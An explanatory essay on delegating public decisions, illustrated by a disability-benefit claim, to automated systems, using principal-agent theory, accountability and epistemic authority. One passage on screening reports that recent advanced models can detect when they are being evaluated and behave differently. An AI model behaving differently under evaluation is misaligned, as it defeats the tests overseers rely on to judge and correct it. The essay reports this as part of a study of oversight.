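# Delegating public decisions to automated systems in a democracy

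## How democratic governments delegate decisions

Voters in a representative democracy make very few public decisions themselves. They elect legislators, who pass statutes and leave ministers to carry them out. Ministers rely on agencies, and agencies rely on their officials. Each step is a *delegation*, in which one party gives another a task or a decision and remains answerable for it. Governments now also delegate to *automated systems*, meaning software that does part or all of the work of a decision. Some of this software follows fixed rules, some applies a statistical model, and some, called AI agents, plans and carries out a series of steps with little human involvement. Whether a government should delegate to such a system depends partly on the software and partly on how delegation works in a democracy, which political scientists have long studied.

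Scholars of delegation mainly use principal-agent theory, which they borrowed from the economics of insurance. It concerns what happens when an *agent* does something for a *principal* who cannot fully see or judge the agent's work. "Agent" does not have its legal meaning here. An agent may be a minister, a doctor or a computer program, and an "AI agent" is only one kind.

### One payment, from the ballot to the signature

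A warehouse worker with a damaged spine applies for a disability payment in a parliamentary democracy. Voters elected the parliament, which passed an act granting the payment to anyone who cannot reasonably be expected to work because of illness or injury. The cabinet, which depends on parliament's support, put a minister in charge of social security. The minister issued regulations on medical evidence and left a benefits office to run the scheme. The office's director assigns the worker's file to an official, who reads it, concludes that the worker meets the test, and signs the approval. The signature binds the state, although no elected politician has heard of the worker.

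This sequence is called the *chain of delegation*. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, Müller and Bergman 2003) traces it through 17 West European countries from 1945 onwards and divides it into four stages: from voters to representatives, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. Everyone between the voters and the official who signs is both an agent to those above and a principal to those below.

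The chain of delegation is simpler in some constitutions than in others. Strøm's earlier essay of the same title (2000) describes parliamentary government as a simple, indirect arrangement that copes fairly well with adverse selection, where a principal picks the wrong agent because it cannot tell good candidates from bad. It deals less reliably with moral hazard, where an agent already in post slackens or departs from the principal's wishes because nobody can notice. In the United States, an agency has several principals at once. *Abdication or Delegation?* (McCubbins, 1999) points out that overruling an agency by statute takes both chambers of Congress and usually the president, so an agency that pleases any one of them may be safe from the rest. Over the past half-century, West European states have also handed powers to regulators and other bodies outside direct political control. *Theory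 and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) counts even health and welfare benefits among the fields concerned.

Expert advisers inform decisions without being part of the chain of delegation. In the warehouse worker's case, a doctor has examined her and reported that she cannot lift, or sit for more than an hour. The doctor has *cognitive authority*, meaning that others accept the doctor's judgement on the question without working it out for themselves. The official has *decision authority*, the legal power to make a decision that binds others. Only the official can award her money, but an official who cannot read the scan and has no other means of doubting the medical report will approve whatever follows from it. The doctor will then have settled the case without any legal power to do so. Much of the difficulty with automated systems is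 of this kind, and it existed before they did.

### Why principals delegate, and how it goes wrong

The most obvious reason to delegate is lack of time. No parliament could read the medical files of everyone who claims a disability payment. Another reason is expertise. Legislators leave drug safety to pharmacologists just as patients rely on doctors, who in turn rely on specialists. A government may also delegate to make its promises believable. If it sets interest rates itself, it will be tempted to cut them before an election, but it can make a promise of restraint more credible by giving the decision to a central bank that it cannot easily instruct. McCubbins reports that critics of the American administrative state have suggested a less creditable motive: legislators who face a public outcry and cannot agree on a solution set up an agency and pass the problem to it.

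Delegation tends to go wrong because the agent knows more about the work than the principal does and may want something different. Suppose the minister judges the director of the benefits office by the size of the backlog. Refusing a thinly documented claim takes ten minutes, while writing to the hospital for the missing records takes three weeks. If the office refuses such claims, the backlog falls and the minister is pleased, but the monthly figures don't show which refusals were sound and which were hasty.

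McCubbins calls the harm from choices like these *agency losses*, as distinct from *agency costs*, which are what the principal spends on employing and supervising the agent. Losses arise when the agent can act without the principal's prior consent, their interests conflict, and the principal has no effective check afterwards. A principal who delegated for expertise may have no such check, since someone who lacks the knowledge to do the work may also lack the knowledge to assess it.

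Scholars have disagreed about how often the three conditions hold. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps. One assumes that bureaucrats will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegation amounts to abdication, and the other assumes that legislative oversight is enough to prevent this. *The Logic of Delegation* (Kiewiet and McCubbins, 1991) used arguments from economics and management theory to attack the pessimistic view, which was the conventional one at the time. In McCubbins's later version of the theory, delegation can succeed if the principal can tell beneficial actions from harmful ones, whether from experience or from what others report, or if the agent has an incentive to take the principal's welfare into account. Each of these helps to bring about the other. McCubbins concedes that if legislators, an agency and the interests it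 regulates are all content to collude, the controls will serve the collusion. The theory explains how a principal can get what it wants, so it is of little help to a public whose own representatives want the wrong thing.

### The four controls

Political scientists usually sort the remedies under four headings: contract design, screening, monitoring and reporting, and institutional checks.

Contract design covers the terms of the delegation: the task, the limits, the rewards, and what happens in case of doubt. McCubbins thinks the burden of proof may be the most important term. Under American law, a manufacturer must prove a new drug safe and effective before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical was hazardous before regulating it. McCubbins wrote in 1999 that the agency had been unable to regulate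 any of the roughly 50,000 chemicals within its jurisdiction, except those that posed an imminent danger. A benefits office faces the same choice about who must prove what. In years when the evidence is unclear, the warehouse worker will lose if she must prove that she is still unfit, but win if the office must prove that she has recovered.

Screening means choosing the agent by examination, professional qualifications or past work. Monitoring and reporting requirements oblige the agent to disclose what it is doing. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, for example, requires agencies to announce that they are considering a rule, take comments from anyone interested, and connect the eventual decision to the evidence. An institutional check lets another body block the agent or act before it. When Congress set up federal regulation of workplace safety, it required one body to identify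 a hazard before another could issue a rule about it.

Much of the effect of these controls comes from officials anticipating them. Officials know that a legislature can cut their budgets or end their careers, so they adjust before anyone has to threaten them. McCubbins cites work by Barry Weingast and Mark Moran on the Federal Trade Commission, which changed its mix of cases after the 1978 election altered the membership of the Senate committee that oversaw it.

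McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, named two styles of monitoring, police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, the principal looks for problems itself by inspecting files, sending auditors and calling hearings. With fire alarms, it waits until somebody complains. Politicians have good reasons to prefer fire alarms. Relying on complaints takes little effort, shows them which problems constituents care about most, and gives them something to take credit for fixing.

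That preference suits the politician better than the applicant. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) collects the ways in which fire alarms fail. The most relevant to a benefits office comes from the economist Canice Prendergast, who points out that clients complain when an official wrongly refuses them but not when an official wrongly pays them. Suppose the office decides 10,000 claims a year, of which it wrongly refuses 300 and wrongly grants 300. If two-thirds of the wrongly refused complain, the minister hears of 200 mistakes, all of them refusals, and concludes that the office is too strict. The 100 who were wrongly refused and said nothing may well be the most ill. To estimate its error rate, the office has to check files itself. A random sample of 500 would turn up about 30 mistakes, roughly half of each kind. Complaints also become less useful when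 people complain about every marginal case, because the minister learns to ignore them.

### Accountability, back up the chain

Accountability runs in the opposite direction to delegation, up towards the voters. Because the word has such positive associations, people use it to mean almost anything. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) proposed a narrow definition that many later writers have adopted. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct (information), the forum can ask questions (debate), and the forum can pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not follow, but they must be possible, or the actor is only supplying information. Publishing data may be useful, but it is not accountability on this definition, because no particular forum has to examine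 the data and nobody has to answer for them. Consultation does not qualify either, because it takes place before the decision and accountability comes after.

If the office turns the warehouse worker down, the official answers for the refusal to the director, the director to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters. Bovens calls this political accountability, and each forum in this chain is also the principal of the actor who answers to it. Other forums are outside the chain. A tribunal can hear her appeal and judge whether the refusal complies with the act. An auditor can examine whether the office spends its money lawfully and well. A medical council can discipline the doctor who wrote a careless report. A disability charity can demand an explanation but usually can't impose consequences if the explanation is poor. Each forum applies different standards,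 so the same refusal may satisfy the auditor but not the tribunal.

A forum often has trouble finding the right person to question. Many officials handle a single decision, and they follow rules written by people who have since left and whose reasons nobody recorded. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding the organisation liable as a body, by holding the person at the top responsible for everything, by blaming every member alike, or by working out what each individual contributed. The last approach is the fairest but takes the most work. Parliaments normally hold the minister responsible instead.

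Three further terms describe whether a delegation remains under control. A delegation is *evaluable* when the principal can find out how well the work is being done, even if the principal could not do it. For example, a minister with no medical training can have a second panel of doctors re-examine a sample of files. A decision is *contestable* when those affected can challenge it before someone able to change it. A delegation is *revocable* when the principal can in practice take the work back. Legislatures sometimes include a sunset clause, under which an agency's powers lapse unless the legislature votes to renew them. Elected governments have also tried to recover powers from central banks, regulators and courts. *Alec Stone Sweet et al on Reversing Delegation?* (HKU Law, 2023) summarises research on this "de-delegation". However, the legal power to take work back is of little use once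 the people who knew how to do it have left.

A delegation can have one of these properties without the others. American courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which rates six arrangements for governing AI, the program is simple enough for any competent statistician to audit if its owner disclosed the method, and several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn tools of this kind. The program was therefore revocable and potentially evaluable, but it was barely contestable, because defendants could not inspect it and could challenge its use only through an ordinary appeal.

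### Where an automated system can enter

Software can take up any of four roles in the warehouse worker's case.

| Role | What the system does | What the official still does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Retrieves earnings and hospital records, and flags gaps in the form | Weighs the facts and decides |
| Advising | Estimates how likely an injury of this kind is to improve within a year | Works out what the estimate means for the claim |
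| Recommending | Proposes that the office grant or refuse the payment | Accepts the proposal or replaces it |
| Deciding | Issues the award or the refusal | Nothing in the individual case, unless she appeals |

The system exercises decision authority only in the last role. In the other three it may have cognitive authority, which can be enough to determine the result. An official with sixty files to clear by Friday may accept every recommendation, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Even a system that only gathers facts can cause a claim to fail by not retrieving one hospital letter. How often and why officials depart from the system's output is therefore better evidence of its influence than the name of its role.

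*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) describes systems that check forms for errors, sort applications by eligibility, and make preliminary decisions in routine cases while passing doubtful ones to a person. Offices may well combine these roles. Such systems are attractive because governments handle so many transactions. The paper cites an estimate of around a billion small transactions a year between British citizens and their government, many of them governed by standard rules.

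### An agent with no career to lose

Wuttke and colleagues examined whether principal-agent theory applies when the agent is a program. They considered six assumptions of the standard model, as listed by the political scientist Gary Miller, and concluded that all six apply to AI in government. They also ran a survey experiment on how citizens react to such delegation. Their conclusion is plainly right for some of the assumptions. The agent's actions affect the outcome, since a wrong output can stop someone's income. The principal cannot readily observe how the agent reaches its results, and even a technically trained administrator may struggle to understand how a complex statistical model does so.

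Other assumptions of the standard model fit only loosely. The model has a single principal who knows the rules of the game and can set the terms in a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A ministry that buys a standard product from one of a few suppliers has little power to set terms, and it has less each year as its own staff forget how to do the work.

The standard model assumes that agents are self-interested and shirk because effort is unpleasant and nobody is watching. This assumption does not fit a program that screens disability claims, because a program does not find effort unpleasant. It can still produce results that the minister does not want if the training data were skewed or someone specified the objective badly. Wuttke and colleagues are too generous to the theory when they treat this as a technical version of conflicting preferences. The two problems may look identical to the applicant,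 but they call for different remedies. Deterrence can work on a lazy official but not on a specification error, which someone has to find and correct.

Many conventional controls on delegation work through anticipation. Officials behave well partly because they fear an audit, and agencies partly because they fear the budget committee. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), financial rewards may not change how an AI agent pursues a goal, monitoring may not keep up with its speed and scale, and it is unclear what effect a fine or social disapproval could have on it. Screening works better, since an office can test a program on thousands of old files before using it on a new one, far more than it could ask of a job applicant. Even so, Rost notes that recent advanced models can detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently, and that disclosing their inner workings does not solve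 this problem. Institutional checks hold up best, because a tribunal can reverse a refusal regardless of the motives of the person or program that issued it.

*Incentive-responsive agents* are AI agents designed to act as though continued service and payment mattered to them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) presents a model in which a program that receives information about its tenure, memory and role behaves, to a measurable degree, as if it valued the future. The paper expressly makes no claim that the program has anything subjective at stake. If the technique proves reliable, designers could use it to make some of the theory's predictions about effort and reward hold again. It would not restore accountability in Bovens's sense, because the operator sets the program's concern for its future as a parameter and can later reset it, and an applicant who has lost her income gains nothing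 when the program loses simulated tenure.

American law reaches a similar position in a different way. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the common law, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though it adds the words "at present" and some scholars dispute the rule. Unlike the program, the people around it have careers, budgets and reputations. When the benefits office installs a system, the incentives that used to apply to the official who read the file must instead apply to the supplier who built the system, the managers who chose its settings and the minister who approved its use. Because more people are involved than before, the tribunal or committee that wants an explanation will need to know in advance which of them must give it.

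## Which judgements may be left to an automated system

The people who must answer for a system also need to know how far they may rely on it. An official who approves a payment because a program recommended it has accepted a judgement second-hand, as officials already do with medical reports. The librarian and philosopher Patrick Wilson studied this kind of reliance in *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983), which introduced the term "cognitive authority" to information studies. Blechinger (2023), in *Cognitive Authority, Expertise, and the Conspiracist Mindset*, quotes Wilson's definition: "influence on one's thoughts that one would consciously recognize as proper."

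The last word excludes automation bias, which no official would want to defend before a tribunal. An official who accepts the program's estimates because they have been right about similar injuries could defend relying on them, and has granted the program cognitive authority.

Wilson treats authority as a relationship between people. The last person on earth could be an expert but not an authority, since nobody would be left to take that person's word. Authority comes in degrees and covers a limited sphere, so the doctor has authority on the warehouse worker's spine but not on what the act means by "reasonably". It also depends on credibility, which Wilson divides into competence and trustworthiness. Expertise does not guarantee credibility, since someone may be an expert in astrology without being credible on any subject.

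According to Wilson, people grant authority based on a source's occupation, formal education, reputation, results, personal trust, and the persuasiveness of what it tells them. A program has no occupation or degree, though people may trust it because of its supplier's reputation. Persuasiveness is a poor reason to trust a program that writes fluently. Many language models display reasoning steps before they answer, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) warns that these steps encourage people to defer to the model, although they may not match the process that produced the answer. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, but it cites medical research suggesting that an explanation can create trust even when its content is random. That leaves results, which can support a program's authority only on questions where somebody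 can tell whether it was right.

### Replacing one's own reasons, or adding to them

Suppose the official has read the worker's file and expects her to be unfit for at least a year, but the program predicts that she will recover in six months. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz and, following him, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski hold that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons on the matter rather than add to them. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, calls this position preemptionism. On this view, the official should stop basing any belief about the worker's recovery on the file, but need not forget what it says.

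The main argument for preemptionism compares track records. Suppose the program is right about 900 of every 1,000 claims and the official about 750, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 300 claims, and the program will be right in 225 of those. An official who always follows her own judgement gets 750 claims right. One who tosses a coin whenever they disagree gets 825, and one who always yields to the program gets 900. Any compromise between the two judgements therefore appears to do worse than always yielding.

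But this assumes that the official can't tell which disagreements with the program they are likely to be right about. Suppose that in 50 of the 1,000 claims the official has a hospital letter that never reached the program, overrides the program only in those cases, and is right in 40 of them. The number of correct decisions rises to 930. Jäger illustrates the general point with a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who carefully planned a long flight as a trainee pilot. His instructor called the plan nonsense, named another route and a lower altitude, and took off without giving a reason. Bocheński followed, but nothing in the story shows that the instructor had considered his possibly good reasons for the original plan.

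On the rival *total-evidence* view, an authority's judgement is a weighty reason that one adds to the others. Katherine Dormandy defends this with elementary probability. If the authority's word and an independent reason both favour a conclusion, and neither makes the other less credible, the two together support it better than the authority's word alone. Preemptionists answer that people will count the same evidence twice, because the authority has usually considered it already. Jäger doubts that this objection can be made precise, but it seems a fair worry when the authority is a statistical program. If the program has already used an alarming scan, an official who lowers its estimate because of that scan has overcorrected. The practical remedy is to attach to every recommendation a list of the documents the program used.

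Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that the usual objections to preemptionism apply with more force to AI. Users who know that a system performs well may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account, and they get none of the signs by which a human expert betrays doubt, such as hesitation. If the system gives no reasons, a doctor who adopts its verdict and drops the medical reasoning is left with nothing underneath the belief. Lange therefore proposes that a user should defer to a system of proven reliability unless one of four things is true:

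- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange's view is closer to preemptionism than the label "total-evidence view" suggests. Where none of the four conditions holds, the official defers to the program and signs what a preemptionist would have signed. But the official must read the file first, because otherwise they could not notice problems such as a missing hospital letter. One official who sees sixty claims a week also cannot detect that the program underestimates back injuries among women. Only the office can find that out, by comparing outcomes across thousands of claims, so part of Lange's test falls to the organisation rather than the official.

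### Whether a program can hold authority at all

All this assumes that one can defer to a program as an authority. Lange accepts a *functional* account, on which an authority is anything that is much better placed than someone else to reach the truth in some domain and can help that person reach it. On this account, a program can be an authority. Some philosophers object that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements. Lange replies that AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, so the requirement of belief must be wrong. But these philosophers are objecting to people treating programs as authorities, so the fact that people do so can't be evidence against the objection.

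Virtue epistemologists, who explain knowledge through the intellectual abilities of the knower, mostly give a different answer. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems are not experts, however accurate their predictions, because they do not have the relation to understanding that expertise requires or show the necessary intellectual abilities. People are therefore not obliged to believe a program just because it is accurate. But a person who successfully makes a system part of their own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority. An official who does not know which cases the program is unfit to judge has presumably not formed such a hybrid.

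Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think the comparison between AI and human experts was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that something may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Lack and colleagues observe that people regularly grant authority to calculators, and may do the same with a language model for a given task if they understand well enough what it does and what it cannot do. For example, a researcher may reasonably use one to summarise articles they have already chosen, knowing that it does not verify the articles or find any that are missing.

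It is also difficult to apply the word "trust" to automated systems. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a widely accepted view that scientists need to trust one another, not merely rely on one another, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held to account. Opaque AI does not fit this view. It can't be trusted in this sense in a benefits office either, for the same reasons that the ordinary incentives of delegation fail when the agent is a program.

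For someone setting up a delegation, the functional account seems good enough for deciding how much weight to give an estimate. If a program forecasts recovery better than the office's doctors, its lack of understanding is no reason to prefer their forecasts. But the virtue theorists are right that the warehouse worker is owed an explanation, and an official who can only repeat the program's answer cannot give her one. Lange concludes that few current systems meet the conditions for justified deference. More capable models alone will not change this, because the conditions include continuing checks on reliability and a way for users to notice when something has gone wrong, and the people who deploy a system have to provide both.

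### Knowing better and having the right to decide

Plato wanted philosophers to rule because they knew what was good for the city. Political theorists now call rule by those who know best *epistocracy*. Its modern defenders include Jason Brennan, who would give the vote only to citizens who pass a test of competence. If a program's answers about disability became more reliable than those of any official or minister, a supporter of epistocracy would have some reason to let it make decisions about disability.

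David Estlund accepts that some people may know better than others what a government should do, and even that handing certain issues to the right experts might bring more justice and prosperity. But he denies that this entitles experts to rule. In his view, political authority must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. According to *Expertise, policy-making and democracy* (Christensen, Holst and Molander, 2022), critics reply that reasonable people also disagree about how to interpret the principles on which democratic decisions rest, so the same requirement might disqualify those decisions too.

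Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, reaches a similar conclusion without the requirement. An expert's orders can bind me only if obeying them makes up for my own unreliability. If identifying the right expert, or working out what the expert requires of me, is as hard for me as judging the original question, obeying gains me nothing. Viehoff thinks this is usually the case in politics. Citizens of a diverse society either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert has authority over everybody.

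Viehoff's argument applies more strongly to some uses of automated systems than to others. People can easily check whether a program forecasts recovery well by comparing last year's forecasts with what happened. It is very hard to identify which program gives the soundest answers about what society owes to people who cannot work, and anyone who could do so would have little need for it.

Viehoff also distinguishes the claim that people must obey experts because they are experts from the claim that experts should fill the offices whose holders people must obey anyway. The official's power to award the payment comes with the post. If the director promoted the wrong candidate, that candidate can still authorise the payment and the better one cannot. Similarly, a program does not gain the power to award money by outperforming every official, though a legislature may give it a legal role because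 it performs well. Viehoff explicitly leaves institutional designers free to take expertise into account. The democratic objection is therefore to inferring power from knowledge, and it does not rule out delegation.

Cristina Lafont's objection goes further, because it applies even to delegations that a parliament has approved. Lafont argues that citizens in a democracy must be able to see themselves as authors of the laws they live under, and that they can't if they must defer blindly to someone else. Citizens defer blindly, in Lafont's sense, when they cannot rule out that the decisions depart from their own interests and considered judgements, and have no effective way to bring the two back into line. This can be true even when they have evidence that the other party is competent. A benefits program might forecast very accurately and still require blind deference if it applied a view of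 who deserves help that nobody had announced or debated.

Christensen and colleagues reply that democracies defer to experts all the time and that little of this deference is blind. According to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, lay people who can't follow an expert's argument can consider how well the expert performs in debate, whether other experts agree, what interests the expert has, and how past judgements turned out. Agreement counts for most when the experts reached it independently. This seriously limits its usefulness for assessing automated systems, because two products may agree only because they were trained on the same office's old decisions.

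Christensen and colleagues use an independent central bank as an example against Lafont. Citizens debate the aims of monetary policy, and a legislature sets them and reviews how the bank has carried them out. Self-government seems to lose nothing by this, although the public could not set an interest rate. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* takes the opposite position to Lafont's, and attributes part of the present distrust of experts to the ideals of unrestricted critical thinking and of respect for every rational person's judgement. One can accept the central bank without going that far. But the example works only because somebody outside the bank has stated its purpose and can find out whether it is succeeding.

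### Ends for citizens, means for experts

Thomas Christiano draws a general rule from arrangements of this kind. Citizens should choose the aims that society pursues, and they may leave credible experts to work out the means. Under this rule, parliament would decide which groups the benefits office should support, and an automated system could identify the people in them.

Lafont at first found the division too simple, because legislation settles people's fundamental rights and is not just a means to an agreed aim. In a later reply to critics, Lafont came close to accepting it, writing that experts may offer technical advice but have no right to impose their values on others. It is harder to settle whether advice can be free of the adviser's values. Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, favours using language models to advise democratic assemblies but rejects the idea that accuracy is all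 one should want from them. An adviser has to select what to mention, prioritise some views, and frame the result for non-specialists, and each of these choices involves values.

An adviser makes value judgements even when answering a single factual question. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make them whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes an empirical hypothesis certain, so whoever accepts it has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Rudner's example, we want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*.

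The warehouse worker's doctor thinks she will probably be able to work again within a year. If the office treats her as a short-term case, it risks ending her payments while she is still in pain, but waiting for better evidence risks paying her after she is fit. The doctor's evidence doesn't determine which mistake the office should prefer. An expert who reports only that she "will recover" has made that choice for the public, probably without noticing.

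Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can state how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 70 per cent has accepted that 70 per cent is the right figure. Isaac Levi argued instead that people who become scientists commit themselves to shared standards of evidence, and so do not have to consult their own values in each case. This may well be how scientists work, but somebody still had to choose the standards.

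Jeffrey's reply suits software better than it suited laboratory scientists. A statistical model can give the office a probability for every claimant and leave the cut-off to the minister, who can announce and defend it. (How to set the cut-off is a matter for the drafting of the system's instructions.) But value judgements have already shaped the probability. In 2000 Heather Douglas showed how this happens, using studies of dioxin in rats. Pathologists looking at the same slides of liver tissue disagreed about which showed tumours, and classifying a doubtful slide either way risks a false alarm or a missed danger. The designers of the benefits program also have to classify doubtful cases. Suppose they count past claimants as "recovered" if their payments stopped within a year. That would include people whose payments stopped because they gave up on the paperwork, so the program would forecast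 a quick recovery for people who are likely to give up.

Christiano's rule still holds, but in a more demanding form. Citizens must set the aim, and someone accountable to them must also decide how much evidence is enough, which mistakes are worse, and what the words in the forecast mean. Experts can explain the consequences of each choice, and should be required to disclose any of these choices they have already made.

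### Four kinds of question

"Should we automate disability decisions?" is too broad a question to answer, because a single disability claim raises several kinds of question and a system may deserve authority on some but not others. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* makes a related point about people, whose expertise covers broad fields but whose authority has a finer-grained scope. The easiest way to sort the questions is to ask what would settle a disagreement about each.

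| Kind of question | Example from the worker's claim | What would settle a disagreement | What the office may leave to a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | When did her last job end? | The payroll record, or proof that it is wrong | Finding and reporting the answer |
| Prediction | Will she be able to sit through a working day a year from now? | An examination in a year's time | Making the estimate, as long as its past estimates hold up |
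| Evaluative judgement | Can she reasonably be expected to work? | A reasoned decision by someone with legal authority, open to appeal | Assembling evidence and similar cases |
| Choice of ends | Is it worse to refuse the sick or to pay the fit? | A vote, or a decision by someone who answers to voters | Working out what each choice would cost |

Recorded facts are the safest to hand over to an automated system, provided that everybody remembers the record may be wrong. A program can establish that the payroll shows an end date of 3 March, but not that the employer typed the date correctly, so the worker must be able to produce the letter that proves it wrong.

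The office should give predictions only as much weight as their past accuracy justifies, so somebody must collect the results. If the office refuses the worker's claim, it will probably never examine her again and never learn whether the forecast was right. If she goes back to lifting boxes because she has run out of money, the payroll will show her as employed and the program will appear to have been correct. The office should treat a forecast that nobody follows up as an opinion, even if it is classed as a prediction.

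Under the act, an official must judge whether a person can *reasonably* be expected to work. The official may know every fact and accept every forecast and still have to decide whether it is reasonable to expect a woman of 58 who can sit for an hour at a time to retrain as a dispatcher. Later events will not show that the answer was wrong. A program could instead predict what a tribunal would decide, and the office could check its predictions. A high rate of agreement with tribunals would be real evidence of quality, and would expose officials whose decisions are erratic. But it measures conformity with past rulings. If tribunals have always underrated chronic pain, an accurate forecast of their decisions will underrate it too, and will fail the first worker who argues the point well. The official can use the forecast as a warning that a decision is unusual, but still has to answer the worker's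 argument.

Parliament and the minister should settle choices of ends before any individual claim is decided. When an official does face such a choice in a claim, it is usually because the system's designers made one without telling anybody. Software can still help the people who have to choose. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) examines tools that summarise what large numbers of citizens want, and argues that the public should use the summaries to see possible directions and common ground, never as binding decisions. What the people want is partly unsettled until they have argued about it, so a program cannot retrieve a finished answer.

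In mathematics, by contrast, even a very hard judgement can be safe to accept from anyone. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules. Once a proof passes, mathematicians can accept the theorem without knowing whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof, and without trusting the author to be competent or honest. They still have to trust the checker, whose core is small enough for specialists to inspect, and confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

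No such checker exists for a finding that someone can reasonably be expected to work, or that a benefit is set at a fair level. The office could in principle prove that its software follows the regulations exactly, but not that the regulations capture what parliament meant by "reasonably". A record of proving a hundred difficult theorems is a reason to trust a system in mathematics, but not on these questions. When the system recommends that the office refuse the warehouse worker, the official still has to read the reasons and decide whether they are good.

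## Estimating whether a delegation is worth making

An office that has sorted its questions by kind knows which ones a system might answer, but not whether it would gain by delegating them. Economists and political scientists estimate the gain with a *spatial model*, which places the possible decisions along a line and measures how far the actual decision falls from the best one.

### What ignorance costs and what bias costs

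The economist Bengt Holmström introduced the standard version in 1977. To apply it to the benefits office, suppose that the only thing left to decide is how many months an award should run before the office reviews it. The right length for a given claimant is θ. The minister wants every award to match θ but does not know it for any individual, while an official who has read the file does. If the award runs for x months, the minister's loss is

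(x − θ)²

Because the formula squares each error, one award that is off by four months counts as much as sixteen awards that are each off by one month. The formula also gives the same weight to an award that is too long as to one that is too short by the same amount. Both are value judgements, and a minister who disagrees with either should use a different formula.

A minister who keeps the decision has to set one length for everybody. The best choice is the average of θ, and the expected loss is then the variance of θ, s². Any other length increases the expected loss by the square of its distance from the average.

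A minister who delegates gets the length that officials prefer. Suppose they dislike carrying out reviews and choose θ + b, where b is their *bias*. Every award is then b months too long, so the loss is b² whatever θ happens to be. The minister should delegate when

b² < s²

or, in other words, when the bias is smaller than the standard deviation of what the minister does not know.

In the textbook case, the unknown θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is the average of (θ − ½)² over that range, which is 1/12. The square root of 1/12 is about 0.29, so delegation is worthwhile as long as the bias is less than 29 per cent of the range. If the right lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 24 months, the variance s² is 48 and the limit on the bias is just under seven months. Officials who added six months to the right length of every award would still do better than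 a minister who gave everybody twelve months.

This limit assumes that the minister delegates without conditions. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes a better solution from Holmström, which lets the agent choose freely up to a cap of 1 − b. The expected loss falls from b² to b² − (4/3)b³. For officials with a six-month bias, the cap is 18 months and the loss falls from 36 to 24. With the best cap, delegation remains worthwhile until the bias reaches half the range, or twelve months.

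All of this requires the minister to know how much claims vary, which may not be possible for a new scheme. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a principal who lacks this knowledge and chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. The principal must still weigh the useful adjustments that a tighter rule would prevent against the bias that a looser rule would let through.

### Agents that also make mistakes

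Officials misread files, and programs make bad estimates. Suppose the agent awards θ + b + e months, where e is a random error with mean zero and variance t². The expected loss is now b² + t², because the cross term 2be also averages zero. The office can use this formula to compare an official with a system.

| Who sets the length | Bias (b) | Typical random error (t) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
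| The minister, with one length for all | – | – | 48 |
| An official | 1 month | 5 months | 1 + 25 = 26 |
| A system | 3 months | 3 months | 9 + 9 = 18 |

The system does better here despite its larger bias. Once the office has measured that bias, it can also subtract three months from every output to bring the loss down to 9, but it can't remove random error this way.

The same correction may not work on officials. If they know that the office will take three months off, they can add three more. A minister may likewise gain little by asking officials for estimates and then deciding alone, because officials who expect the minister to adjust their reports have a motive to distort them. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal does better to hand over control than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative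 to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. These results depend on the agent anticipating what the principal will do, so they apply much less to a program with fixed settings than to an official or a supplier.

### Close allies and uncertain principals

According to the *ally principle*, a principal should choose the agent whose preferences are closest to its own. This follows from the model if the candidates are equally accurate, since they then differ only in b². The principle fails in the comparison above, where the official is the closer ally but the system is the better choice. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, reports that Jonathan Bendor, Amihai Glazer and Thomas Hammond likewise concluded in a 2001 survey of delegation theories that the principle holds for fully informed agents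 but not for agents of differing capacity.

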